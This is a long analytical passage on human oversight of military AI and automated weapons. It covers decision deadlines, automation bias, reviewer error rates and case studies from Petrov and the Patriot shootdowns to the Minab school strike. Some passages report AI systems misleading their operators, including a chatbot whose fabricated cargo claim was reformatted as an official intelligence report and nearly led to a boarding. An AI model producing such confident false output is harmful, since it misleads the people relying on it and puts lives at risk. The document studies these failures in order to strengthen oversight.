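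The United States and China discussed human control of military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

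Neither account mentions a means of deactivation, and a human can be involved in a decision without anyone being able to reverse it. Bessent's version is also hard to reconcile with weapons already in service. Phalanx, for example, would comply only if switching the gun on counts as human involvement.

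## Judging whether to override in the time available

An operator with a stop control still has to know when to use it. The operator must weigh the machine's output against other evidence before a deadline, with some idea of how often the machine is wrong. The deadline is the easiest of these to work out beforehand because it depends mostly on distances and speeds.

### How many seconds remain

Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 30 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 300 metres a second. The crew must hit it before it comes within 6 kilometres. The missile covers those 24 kilometres in 80 seconds and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it, so the crew has 60 seconds to decide:

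decision time = (distance at detection − distance at latest intercept) ÷ missile speed − interceptor flight time

Routine steps take up part of that minute. Software has to confirm that the radar echo is a real object, a sailor has to report it, and someone has to carry out the order. In the last column, these steps are assumed to take 15 seconds.

| Missile speed | Time to cover 24 km | Time to decide | Time left after routine steps |
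|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 80 s | 60 s | 45 s |
| 600 m/s | 40 s | 20 s | 5 s |
| 900 m/s | 27 s | under 7 s | none |

For the fastest missile, the commander has to decide in advance whether the system may fire by itself at such tracks. With a slower missile travelling at 600 metres a second, a sailor has time to react but hardly any time to think, so the commander should probably decide in advance in that case too.

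A crew can also gain time by detecting the missile sooner. To have a full minute against the fastest missile, they would need to detect it 78 kilometres away. The ship's own radar cannot do that if the missile flies just above the waves, because the curve of the Earth hides it until it is roughly 30 kilometres away. Radar on an aircraft can detect it from farther away, so the time available for an override may depend on whether an aircraft is already in the air.

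The deadline for stopping an attack can be later than the deadline for starting one. If the crew can destroy an interceptor in flight, they can launch it at once and keep checking the target while it flies. That gives them up to 27 seconds instead of 7 against the fastest missile. However, every false alarm uses up an interceptor, and the method doesn't work for guns because the crew can't stop a shell after firing it.

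Many targets involve no such deadline. A truck may stay in view for ten minutes, and a building will still be there next week. If staff have only a minute to check a building, that limit comes from the plan, which the commander can change.

### What an alert is worth

In the threshold example, where 5% of tracks are hostile, the loose setting raises 68 alerts for every 1,000 tracks, 49 of them for hostile tracks and 19 for harmless ones. A track that triggers an alert therefore has a 72% chance of being hostile.

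Now suppose the operator notices that the aircraft is answering radio calls. If half of harmless aircraft answer and 5% of hostile ones do, the aircraft would answer in about 9.5 of the 19 false alerts and about 2.5 of the 49 true ones. The chance that this aircraft is hostile falls to about 21%.

Whether to stop the system then depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a miss is R times as bad as a wrongful engagement, firing is the better choice when the chance that the track is hostile is above 1 ÷ (1 + R).

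| A miss, compared with a wrongful engagement | Fire if the chance is above | Alert alone (72%) | Alert and radio answer (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as bad | 83% | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Equally bad | 50% | Fire | Hold fire |
| Ten times as bad | 9% | Fire | Fire |

The bottom right-hand cell is hard to accept because about four in five of those shots would hit something harmless. It could still be right if the other aircraft are cheap drones and the missiles could sink the ship. The top row fits the earlier case, in which each missile kills 30 people and each airliner carries 150. In that case the operator should stop the system even without contrary evidence.

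Operators can also use this arithmetic to decide which checks are worth the time. If a miss is ten times as bad as firing on a friendly, the operator should hold fire only on evidence that favours "friendly" by at least 26 to 1. A check that can favour "friendly" by only 10 to 1 cannot change the decision by itself, so an operator with time for just one check should choose a stronger one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, 3 to 1 is enough.

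Two checks of 10 to 1 would bring the chance down to about 2.5%, low enough to hold fire in every row of the table, but only if the checks are independent. Two officers who read the same radar track on different screens count as one check, because they are relying on the same evidence.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how convincing agreement between reports can be. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, the platoon's snipers reported movement, and its machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers and gunners may well have been looking at the same movement, with the intercepts already in mind. If so, the three reports together were little stronger as evidence than one. Ramos thinks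 software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting it make the decision.

The share of hostile tracks matters as much as the evidence. If half of all tracks are hostile, a track that triggers an alert has a 98% chance of being hostile, and the radio answer lowers this only to 83%. A crew that expects an attack is therefore right to demand more evidence before holding fire. But a mistaken expectation distorts how the crew interprets every later track.

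Nobody can do these calculations with a missile on the way, and in practice many of the inputs are guesses. The calculations are more useful in planning, when staff can turn them into a short rule, such as holding fire on any track that is climbing along an air route and answering on a civil frequency.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

An operator who reviews hundreds of recommendations needs good habits more than good arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the machine's errors and wrongly reverses 5% of its correct outputs. These are the results for 1,000 outputs:

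| Machine's error rate | Errors without review | Errors the reviewer misses | Correct outputs reversed | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

The same reviewer slightly reduces the worse machine's errors but nearly triples the better one's. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reviewer does more harm than good whenever the machine's error rate is below about 9%. A reviewer who catches half of the better machine's errors helps only if they wrongly reverse less than about 1% of its correct outputs.

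However, the two errors are often not equally bad. If approving a mistaken strike is ten times as bad as cancelling a sound one, this reviewer is useful even when the machine is wrong only 2% of the time, but stops being useful when that rate falls to around 1%. This is a good argument for keeping human approval of strikes on buildings, where wrongly cancelling a strike usually only delays it.

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of the machine's errors as the machine improves. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer who sees one bad recommendation a week will probably miss a larger share of them than one who sees ten a day.

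Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that screeners check, which keeps the screeners alert and measures how much they miss. Armed forces could do the same with false targets, though only in exercises, because a planted target in a live system could lead to a real attack.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

In the classic experiment on automation bias, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simple simulator. All had fully accurate gauges, and some also had a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for those with gauges alone. They followed its recommendations in 65% of cases where the gauges contradicted them.

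Professional training did not prevent airline pilots from acting on a false engine-fire warning in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias* (1998). The pilots' other instruments looked normal, but all of those who faced the warning shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing other signs of a fire, although there had been none.

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with money depending on the result. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. An operator who remembers one bad recommendation may reject many good ones. In the reviewer example, this does more harm than trusting the machine too much if the machine is accurate.

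In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied both over-reliance on AI and aversion to it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

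This might mean that a short introductory course on AI makes an officer a worse reviewer than no course. The study compared different people and did not train anyone, so it cannot confirm that. Its participants were also members of the public, with nothing at stake if they shot down the wrong aircraft.

There is less evidence from serving personnel. Paul Lushenko, a U.S. Army officer, ran a survey experiment with officers at the Army and Naval war colleges and found that their trust in military AI depended on how effective it seemed and how it was overseen. Judging by their survey answers, these officers apparently do not trust machines blindly. But most of the students in the simulator followed the computer even though they had been told it could be wrong. The survey did not measure how often officers correctly reject a bad target.

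The timing of an AI's advice seems to matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues found that wrong advice from an AI harmed people's judgments more if they saw it before making their own. This supports Wilcox and Metcalf's recommendation that planners work on a problem before consulting the AI. For target review, an officer could look at the imagery and write down what the building seems to be before the software displays its label. This takes perhaps a minute, which is practical for buildings but far too long for missiles.

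### Override quality in civilian work

Data on whether overrides were right are scarce in the military but good in a few civilian fields. The closest comparison is bail, where American judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial and, in some places, see an algorithm's recommendation first. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured the results of judges' overrides. A judge who detains a defendant never learns how that person would have behaved if released, so the researchers estimated this by comparing stricter and more lenient judges.

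In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

Hiring shows a similar pattern. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that gave applicants a test and let managers overrule its recommendations. The managers who most often overruled the test hired workers who left sooner.

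The best counterexample comes from child protection. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied an American hotline where staff saw a computed risk score for each family. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and staff were more likely to depart from the recommendation in those cases, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records.

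This suggests that overrides are useful when the reviewer has relevant information the machine lacks, and that a reviewer's general sense of having better judgement is a poor reason to override. A drone operator who can see children in a yard is in the same position as the hotline worker. An officer who sees only the machine's label and a satellite picture it has already analysed is probably closer to the average bail judge.

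The comparison with bail judges is limited because they face no enemy trying to deceive the algorithm, but armed forces have the same problem with missing results. A commander who cancels a strike seldom finds out whether the target was genuine. A unit that investigates only the strikes that went wrong will therefore learn about errors it failed to override, but not about its mistaken overrides.

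### Petrov and the *Vincennes*

Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human in the loop on nuclear weapons presumably have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellites reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. He correctly treated the warning as false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. The warning system used computers but nothing that would now count as AI.

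Petrov later said he doubted the warning because the system was new, ground radar showed nothing, and a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at that stage, because the radars could not have detected missiles until they rose above the horizon several minutes later. The small number of missiles was much stronger evidence. If, for illustration, one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while almost every false alarm would look this small, then so small a number would be nearly 100 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack.

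Petrov's decision is good evidence that a person can use knowledge that a warning system lacks. The case is famous because he was right, so we can learn little from it about how often people do this. He was also deciding whether to pass on or dismiss a report, not whether to stop a weapon. If he had passed it on, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending and had sent a military one.

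O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew, and that there was no significant AI at the time. The captain ordered the shot, so there was no automatic attack to override. The crew was already in combat and had been warned about Iranian fighters, which made a hostile aircraft seem likely from the start. Several people in the same room then repeated the same mistaken identification, which increased confidence in it even though they had no new evidence.

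Software that only displayed "climbing" in large letters might have saved the airliner. The case therefore fits poorly with the assumption that the human is the safeguard and the machine is the risk, though the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which automation did play a part, fit poorly with the opposite assumption.

### Twenty seconds per name

The best-known report of hurried review concerns Lavender, a system Israel used in the Gaza war to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack. The officers said staff served as a "rubber stamp" even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

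The Israeli military disputed this account. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides accept that software helped to sort information about people, but the reported review times and error rate rest on testimony from anonymous officers.

If those officers were right, the check was too narrow as well as too short. They said its main purpose was to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. That would catch an error such as a phone that a suspect had given to his wife, but not a man whom the software had mistaken for a fighter. Suppose 100 names in 1,000 are wrong and 20 of those belong to women. A perfect check of this kind leaves 80 errors, even if officers spend ten minutes on it. To find those, they would need different evidence, such as a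 recent report from someone who knew the person.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

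The American military had once classified the site as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst flagged changes there in 2019 but used a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. At least two other intelligence databases have also never been connected to it. The core of the system dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entries, and should have been replaced by an automated one years ago.

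People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven then recommended the site as a target for the first day. They also said that some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

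O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. The military has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which fits Bloomberg's account but is only his assessment. It seems fairly well established that an out-of-date record was the original error and that people approved the strike, but it is unclear how much Maven's recommendation influenced them.

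The record would have been wrong even without AI. Maven may have added the appearance of a second opinion. If the software took its label from the database, its recommendation and the database entry were a single piece of evidence, and an officer who saw them agree learned nothing new. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies current military work can speed up the same error.

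Time was short mainly because of the plan. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Maven had cut some of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Checking each of 1,000 sites against recent images and public maps for 30 minutes would have taken 50 analysts ten hours each. That is not a large effort for the opening of a war, and they could have done it in the weeks before.

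Leaders hide and launchers move once a war begins, which is a reasonable argument for striking quickly on the first day, but it applies poorly to a fixed site that had been in the database for years. American doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is still unclear whether Central Command carried out the vetting.

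### What changed in Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. The military also added more public information to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

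Adding public information is probably the most valuable change, because it is independent of the military's own records. A commercial map may show a school where the target database still lists a barracks.

Flags can also direct scarce review time to where it is needed. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 listed sites are now civilian, and that the software flags 8 of these and 10% of the others. Checking the 107 flagged sites at 30 minutes each takes about 54 hours, compared with 500 for the full list. But only about one flag in 13 is correct, so analysts may start to dismiss them, as F-35 maintainers did with false alerts. The software also misses two civilian sites, and a busy officer may take the absence of a flag as clearance.

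Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If an analyst rejects a flagged target and nobody changes the record, the same building can appear on the next list. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence will cause another such strike. Maven's earlier record is not very reassuring either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of the early use of military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the technology had reduced civilian harm.

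### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026 an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The report "almost started a war", according to one source quoted by Lillis and Cohen (2026), who broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

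Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives CNN's account of the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

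AI played a more direct part here than in the other cases, because the chatbot itself produced the false claim, but the whole account comes from four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

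The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers are used to relying on reports in that format, and the format did not show that the central claim came from a chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

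Officials stopped the operation, so human judgment worked in the end, but what made them look again is not publicly known. The check was a working safeguard if a standing rule required it, but if it happened only because someone had doubts, officials could miss the next false report.

They also had more time than it might have seemed with aircraft already overhead. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometres in a day, and a navy can follow it while analysts recheck the manifest. Following the ship would have left them free to board it later or let it go, but they could not have undone a boarding. A commander with a report like this could have asked for the original manifest and a second reading by someone who had not seen the chatbot's answer, which would probably have taken less than an hour.

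## Taking over from the machine and what can go wrong

An operator who decides in time to overrule a system still has to take control of it. This transfer of control from machine to human is called a handover, and it includes the time the operator needs to understand the situation.

Suppose a drone has taken a wrong route and is flying at 50 metres a second towards a village 3 kilometres away. The operator has 60 seconds to take over and turn it. The times in this table are invented.

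| Step | Time | What can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 15 s | The operator is bored, or trusts the display | Someone outside the crew raises the alarm |
| Send the command | 2 s | The link is jammed, or the operator uses the wrong control | The drone carries on as before |
| Confirm who has control | 3 s | The confirmation gets lost, or two people each think the other is flying | The controls do nothing, or people give different answers |
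| Understand the situation | 20 s | The operator relies on an old picture | The operator has to reverse their first action |
| Act by hand | 10 s | The operator's skill has faded | The operator overcorrects or skips a step |

The handover takes 50 seconds, which leaves ten seconds to spare. Ordering the drone to circle would take only 20 seconds, because the operator could do it before working out where the drone should go instead. If a system has a safe state, such as circling or holding fire, it is usually best to order that before taking manual control. There is no such state for a ship in a crowded strait or a battery under missile attack.

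### Noticing the problem and sending the command

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the U.S. Army's air defence centre, asked how to make a crew alert at the right time when its work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with the Patriot air-defence missile and similar systems for more than 35 years, repeats the question in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He thought it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant while watching a machine.

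An early military experiment supports this view. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had British servicemen watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice its usual distance. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. The pointer made about two dozen of these jumps an hour, while a missile crew may see nothing unusual for weeks.

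A command sent by satellite always arrives a little late. If the satellite is 36,000 kilometres up, the picture takes about a quarter of a second to reach the operator, and the command takes as long to return. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 24 metres during that round trip. Processing the video adds to the delay, which hardly matters for a change of route but can matter a great deal in a landing or the last second of an attack.

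Jamming can block either the command or the confirmation, and the operator cannot tell which. If each message has a 30% chance of getting lost, the operator will receive no confirmation 51% of the time, and in about two-fifths of those cases the drone has received the command anyway. Operators will naturally resend the command, so a stop command has to be safe to repeat, which is another reason for separate stop and permit controls. If the jamming is continuous, repeating the command does not help, and the drone does whatever its settings specify for lost contact.

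Jamming may also freeze the operator's video, and a frozen picture of an empty road looks much like a live one. The display should therefore show how old the picture is. It should also show the last moment a stop command can still work, so nobody presses the button too late and assumes the attack has been called off.

### How long people take to regain control

Most experiments on handover time involve civilians in driving simulators. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control of a self-driving car when there was no emergency. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds while reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, so a system designed around the median would give some people far too little time.

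Hurrying people makes them faster but less careful. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues found that drivers with five seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted sooner than those with seven, but generally made worse decisions. Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they have regained full control. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

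A military handover could be faster than a driver's because soldiers train more on their equipment. It could also be slower, because an air-defence operator may have to work out what a dozen aircraft are doing, while a driver only has to look at the road.

Manual skill seems to fade unevenly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly still good, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures without the computer's help. These civilian pilots had learned to fly by hand, whereas a drone operator who has never flown without automation has no earlier manual skill to rely on.

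*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), by Cummings and Guerlain, describes the best-known military experiment on workload, in which 42 U.S. Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight to new targets. Participants did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, and understood the situation less well. Because the missiles flew themselves and participants only chose new targets, 12 is far too high an estimate of how many vehicles one person could control by hand.

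### The British Tornado

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

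Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step. Hawley says that the Army trusted the mode too much after the war. It then reduced the training and experience of its crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers, but the Army ignored it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The display showed it coming straight at the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

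The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many causes. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the crew got no cockpit warning. The aircraft could also have identified itself with a second, unencrypted set of codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment.

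The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had little information about other aircraft in the area that might have made them doubt the display.

The Ministry of Defence found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system, and a real missile might have killed them while they waited. The American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

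According to both governments' accounts, the crew decided to fire. The handover failed at the first step because nothing available to the crew showed that the machine was wrong.

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. Batteries kept Patriot in automatic mode and put their launchers on standby, so the software could still choose targets but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

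On 2 April 2003, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for the nonexistent missile and found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 returning to an aircraft carrier. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

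The official summary sounds more like an account of a decision to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that, according to the summary, headquarters had to launch an interceptor quickly and ordered the battery to "launch status". The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile.

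If Hawley is right, the director was confused about the mode and unknowingly gave an order to fire. If the summary is right instead, the director took a second look, but the check failed because two batteries had reported the same missile. Their agreement would have been weak evidence if the same interference had affected both radars.

The standby rule was dangerous because the same command had different effects in different modes. In semi-automatic mode, making a launcher ready only prepares it, and someone still has to authorise the shot. In automatic mode, making a standby launcher ready also fires it if the software has a target. To use the new procedure safely, the director had to remember which mode several distant batteries were in while a missile seemed to be approaching.

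Switching fully to semi-automatic mode would have removed that confusion, but not the danger. An operator would still have seen a track labelled as a ballistic missile, had little time to decide, and been strongly trained to trust the label. Hawley also says ballistic missile defence needs more automation than semi-automatic mode provides. Switching to manual control only for aircraft would not have saved White, because the software had classified his aircraft as a missile.

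Patriot's crews can abort an interceptor in flight, so the crew had one more chance to stop the attack. An Army board thought the director had enough evidence to abort. Hawley disagrees, calling the board's view hindsight bias.

### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over the same period, and Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a target once in every million observations, two million observations would be expected to produce two such errors.

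The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the system, through changes to software, displays and training. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft, better identification equipment and better links between air-defence systems. Britain decided to check every aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and to make the Tornado warn its crew if that equipment failed.

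The Army increased oversight of decisions to fire, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and taught operators to query the system about how it had classified a track. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted the system could be wrong.

But by 2017 training was still not much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents still happened in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley concludes that with a poorly trained crew, a supervised system is "a de facto fully automated system". This is a serious problem for the board's recommendation, because extra controls are of little use to a crew that does not know when to use them.

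Friendly fire is still a problem in air defence. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a Houthi drone and missile attack had come earlier than the crew expected, which put more stress on them and their equipment.

### Who was steering the *John S. McCain*

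A crew can also lose control of a machine that is working properly. On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering the crowded Singapore Strait before dawn. At about 5:19 the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, and ordered a sailor at the next station, the lee helm, to take over speed control.

Steering also went to the lee helm by mistake, at 5:20:39 according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to stay on course, but the transfer returned it to the centre, and the ship began to drift left. The helmsman's wheel no longer controlled the rudder, so at 5:21 he reported that the ship had lost steering.

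The captain then ordered the ship to slow down. The ship has two propeller shafts, and the crew had not linked their throttles. The sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left shaft, and the right one kept pushing at nearly full power for more than a minute. This turned the ship further left, towards the tanker Alnic MC. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that nobody on the bridge was checking how the sailor at the lee helm carried out orders.

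Sailors at a backup station in the stern took over the steering at 5:23:01, the helmsman took it back 15 seconds later, and the stern station took it again 11 seconds after that. The US Navy counts this as the fifth transfer. During these changes the stern station turned the rudder 33 degrees to the left, which turned the ship towards the tanker. The Navy blames a sailor who failed to check the rudder's position before taking control, while the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the Singaporean report, describes the rudder movement as a steering test.

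The tanker hit the ship at 5:23:58, three minutes and 19 seconds after the first transfer, killing ten sailors. By then, the crew had matched the throttles and almost stopped the turn. Steering had been available the whole time, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures*.

The captain had put the steering into backup manual mode about 45 minutes earlier. In that mode, crew at any of the ship's five steering stations could take control without permission from the crew at the station that had it. This is useful if a station is on fire and nobody there can give permission, but the NTSB found that it also removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. A better design would probably let any station take control in an emergency, but sound an alarm at the station that loses it and show everyone on the bridge who is steering.

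Training was also poor. Several of the sailors at the controls were on loan from a ship with a different steering system, and even the senior officer responsible for training standards did not properly understand how to transfer control. The ship's automation was much simpler than current AI, but an operator taking over a drone from a colleague or a computer can make the same mistake.

Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes four near misses that were reported later, none of which involved broken steering equipment. In one, the bridge reported a loss of steering and a sailor at the stern station operated switches to take control. The stern station already had control from the previous day's checks, so the sailor actually returned control to the bridge. In another, a sailor mistook a ringing phone for the steering alarm and took control without permission while two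 ships were sailing side by side. In a third, the crew thought the autopilot was on when it was off, and their ship drifted about 40 degrees off course towards a tug.

### Catapult launches

The crews in the near misses had to correct something, but sometimes it is safer to leave the machine alone. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps their hands off the control stick while the flight computer sets the angle at which the jet leaves the deck. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, quotes the Navy's flight manual, which tells the pilot to "attempt to remain out of the loop" but to watch the launch closely.

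The catapult accelerates the jet to flying speed in about two seconds, so even a skilled pilot has hardly any time to see an error, judge its size and move the stick by the right amount. The acceleration also pushes the pilot's arm backwards, so a hand on the stick could pull it by accident. Kahn says that manual correction makes errors and crashes more likely.

A launch is unusually well suited to automation because it is short, engineers can test it thousands of times, the pilot has little information that the computer lacks, and no enemy is disguising the deck. Patriot crews in 2003 also had little time, but their other conditions were almost the opposite. The launch is therefore a good argument against touching the controls by reflex, but it is weak evidence that software can be trusted to identify aircraft.

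The pilot still has a job during the launch, because the catapult or an engine may fail. Military operators can have a similar rule for each automatic action, taking over only for a short list of problems. For a drone landing itself, the list might include a vehicle on the runway but not a slight wobble in a crosswind.

### What a successful takeover costs

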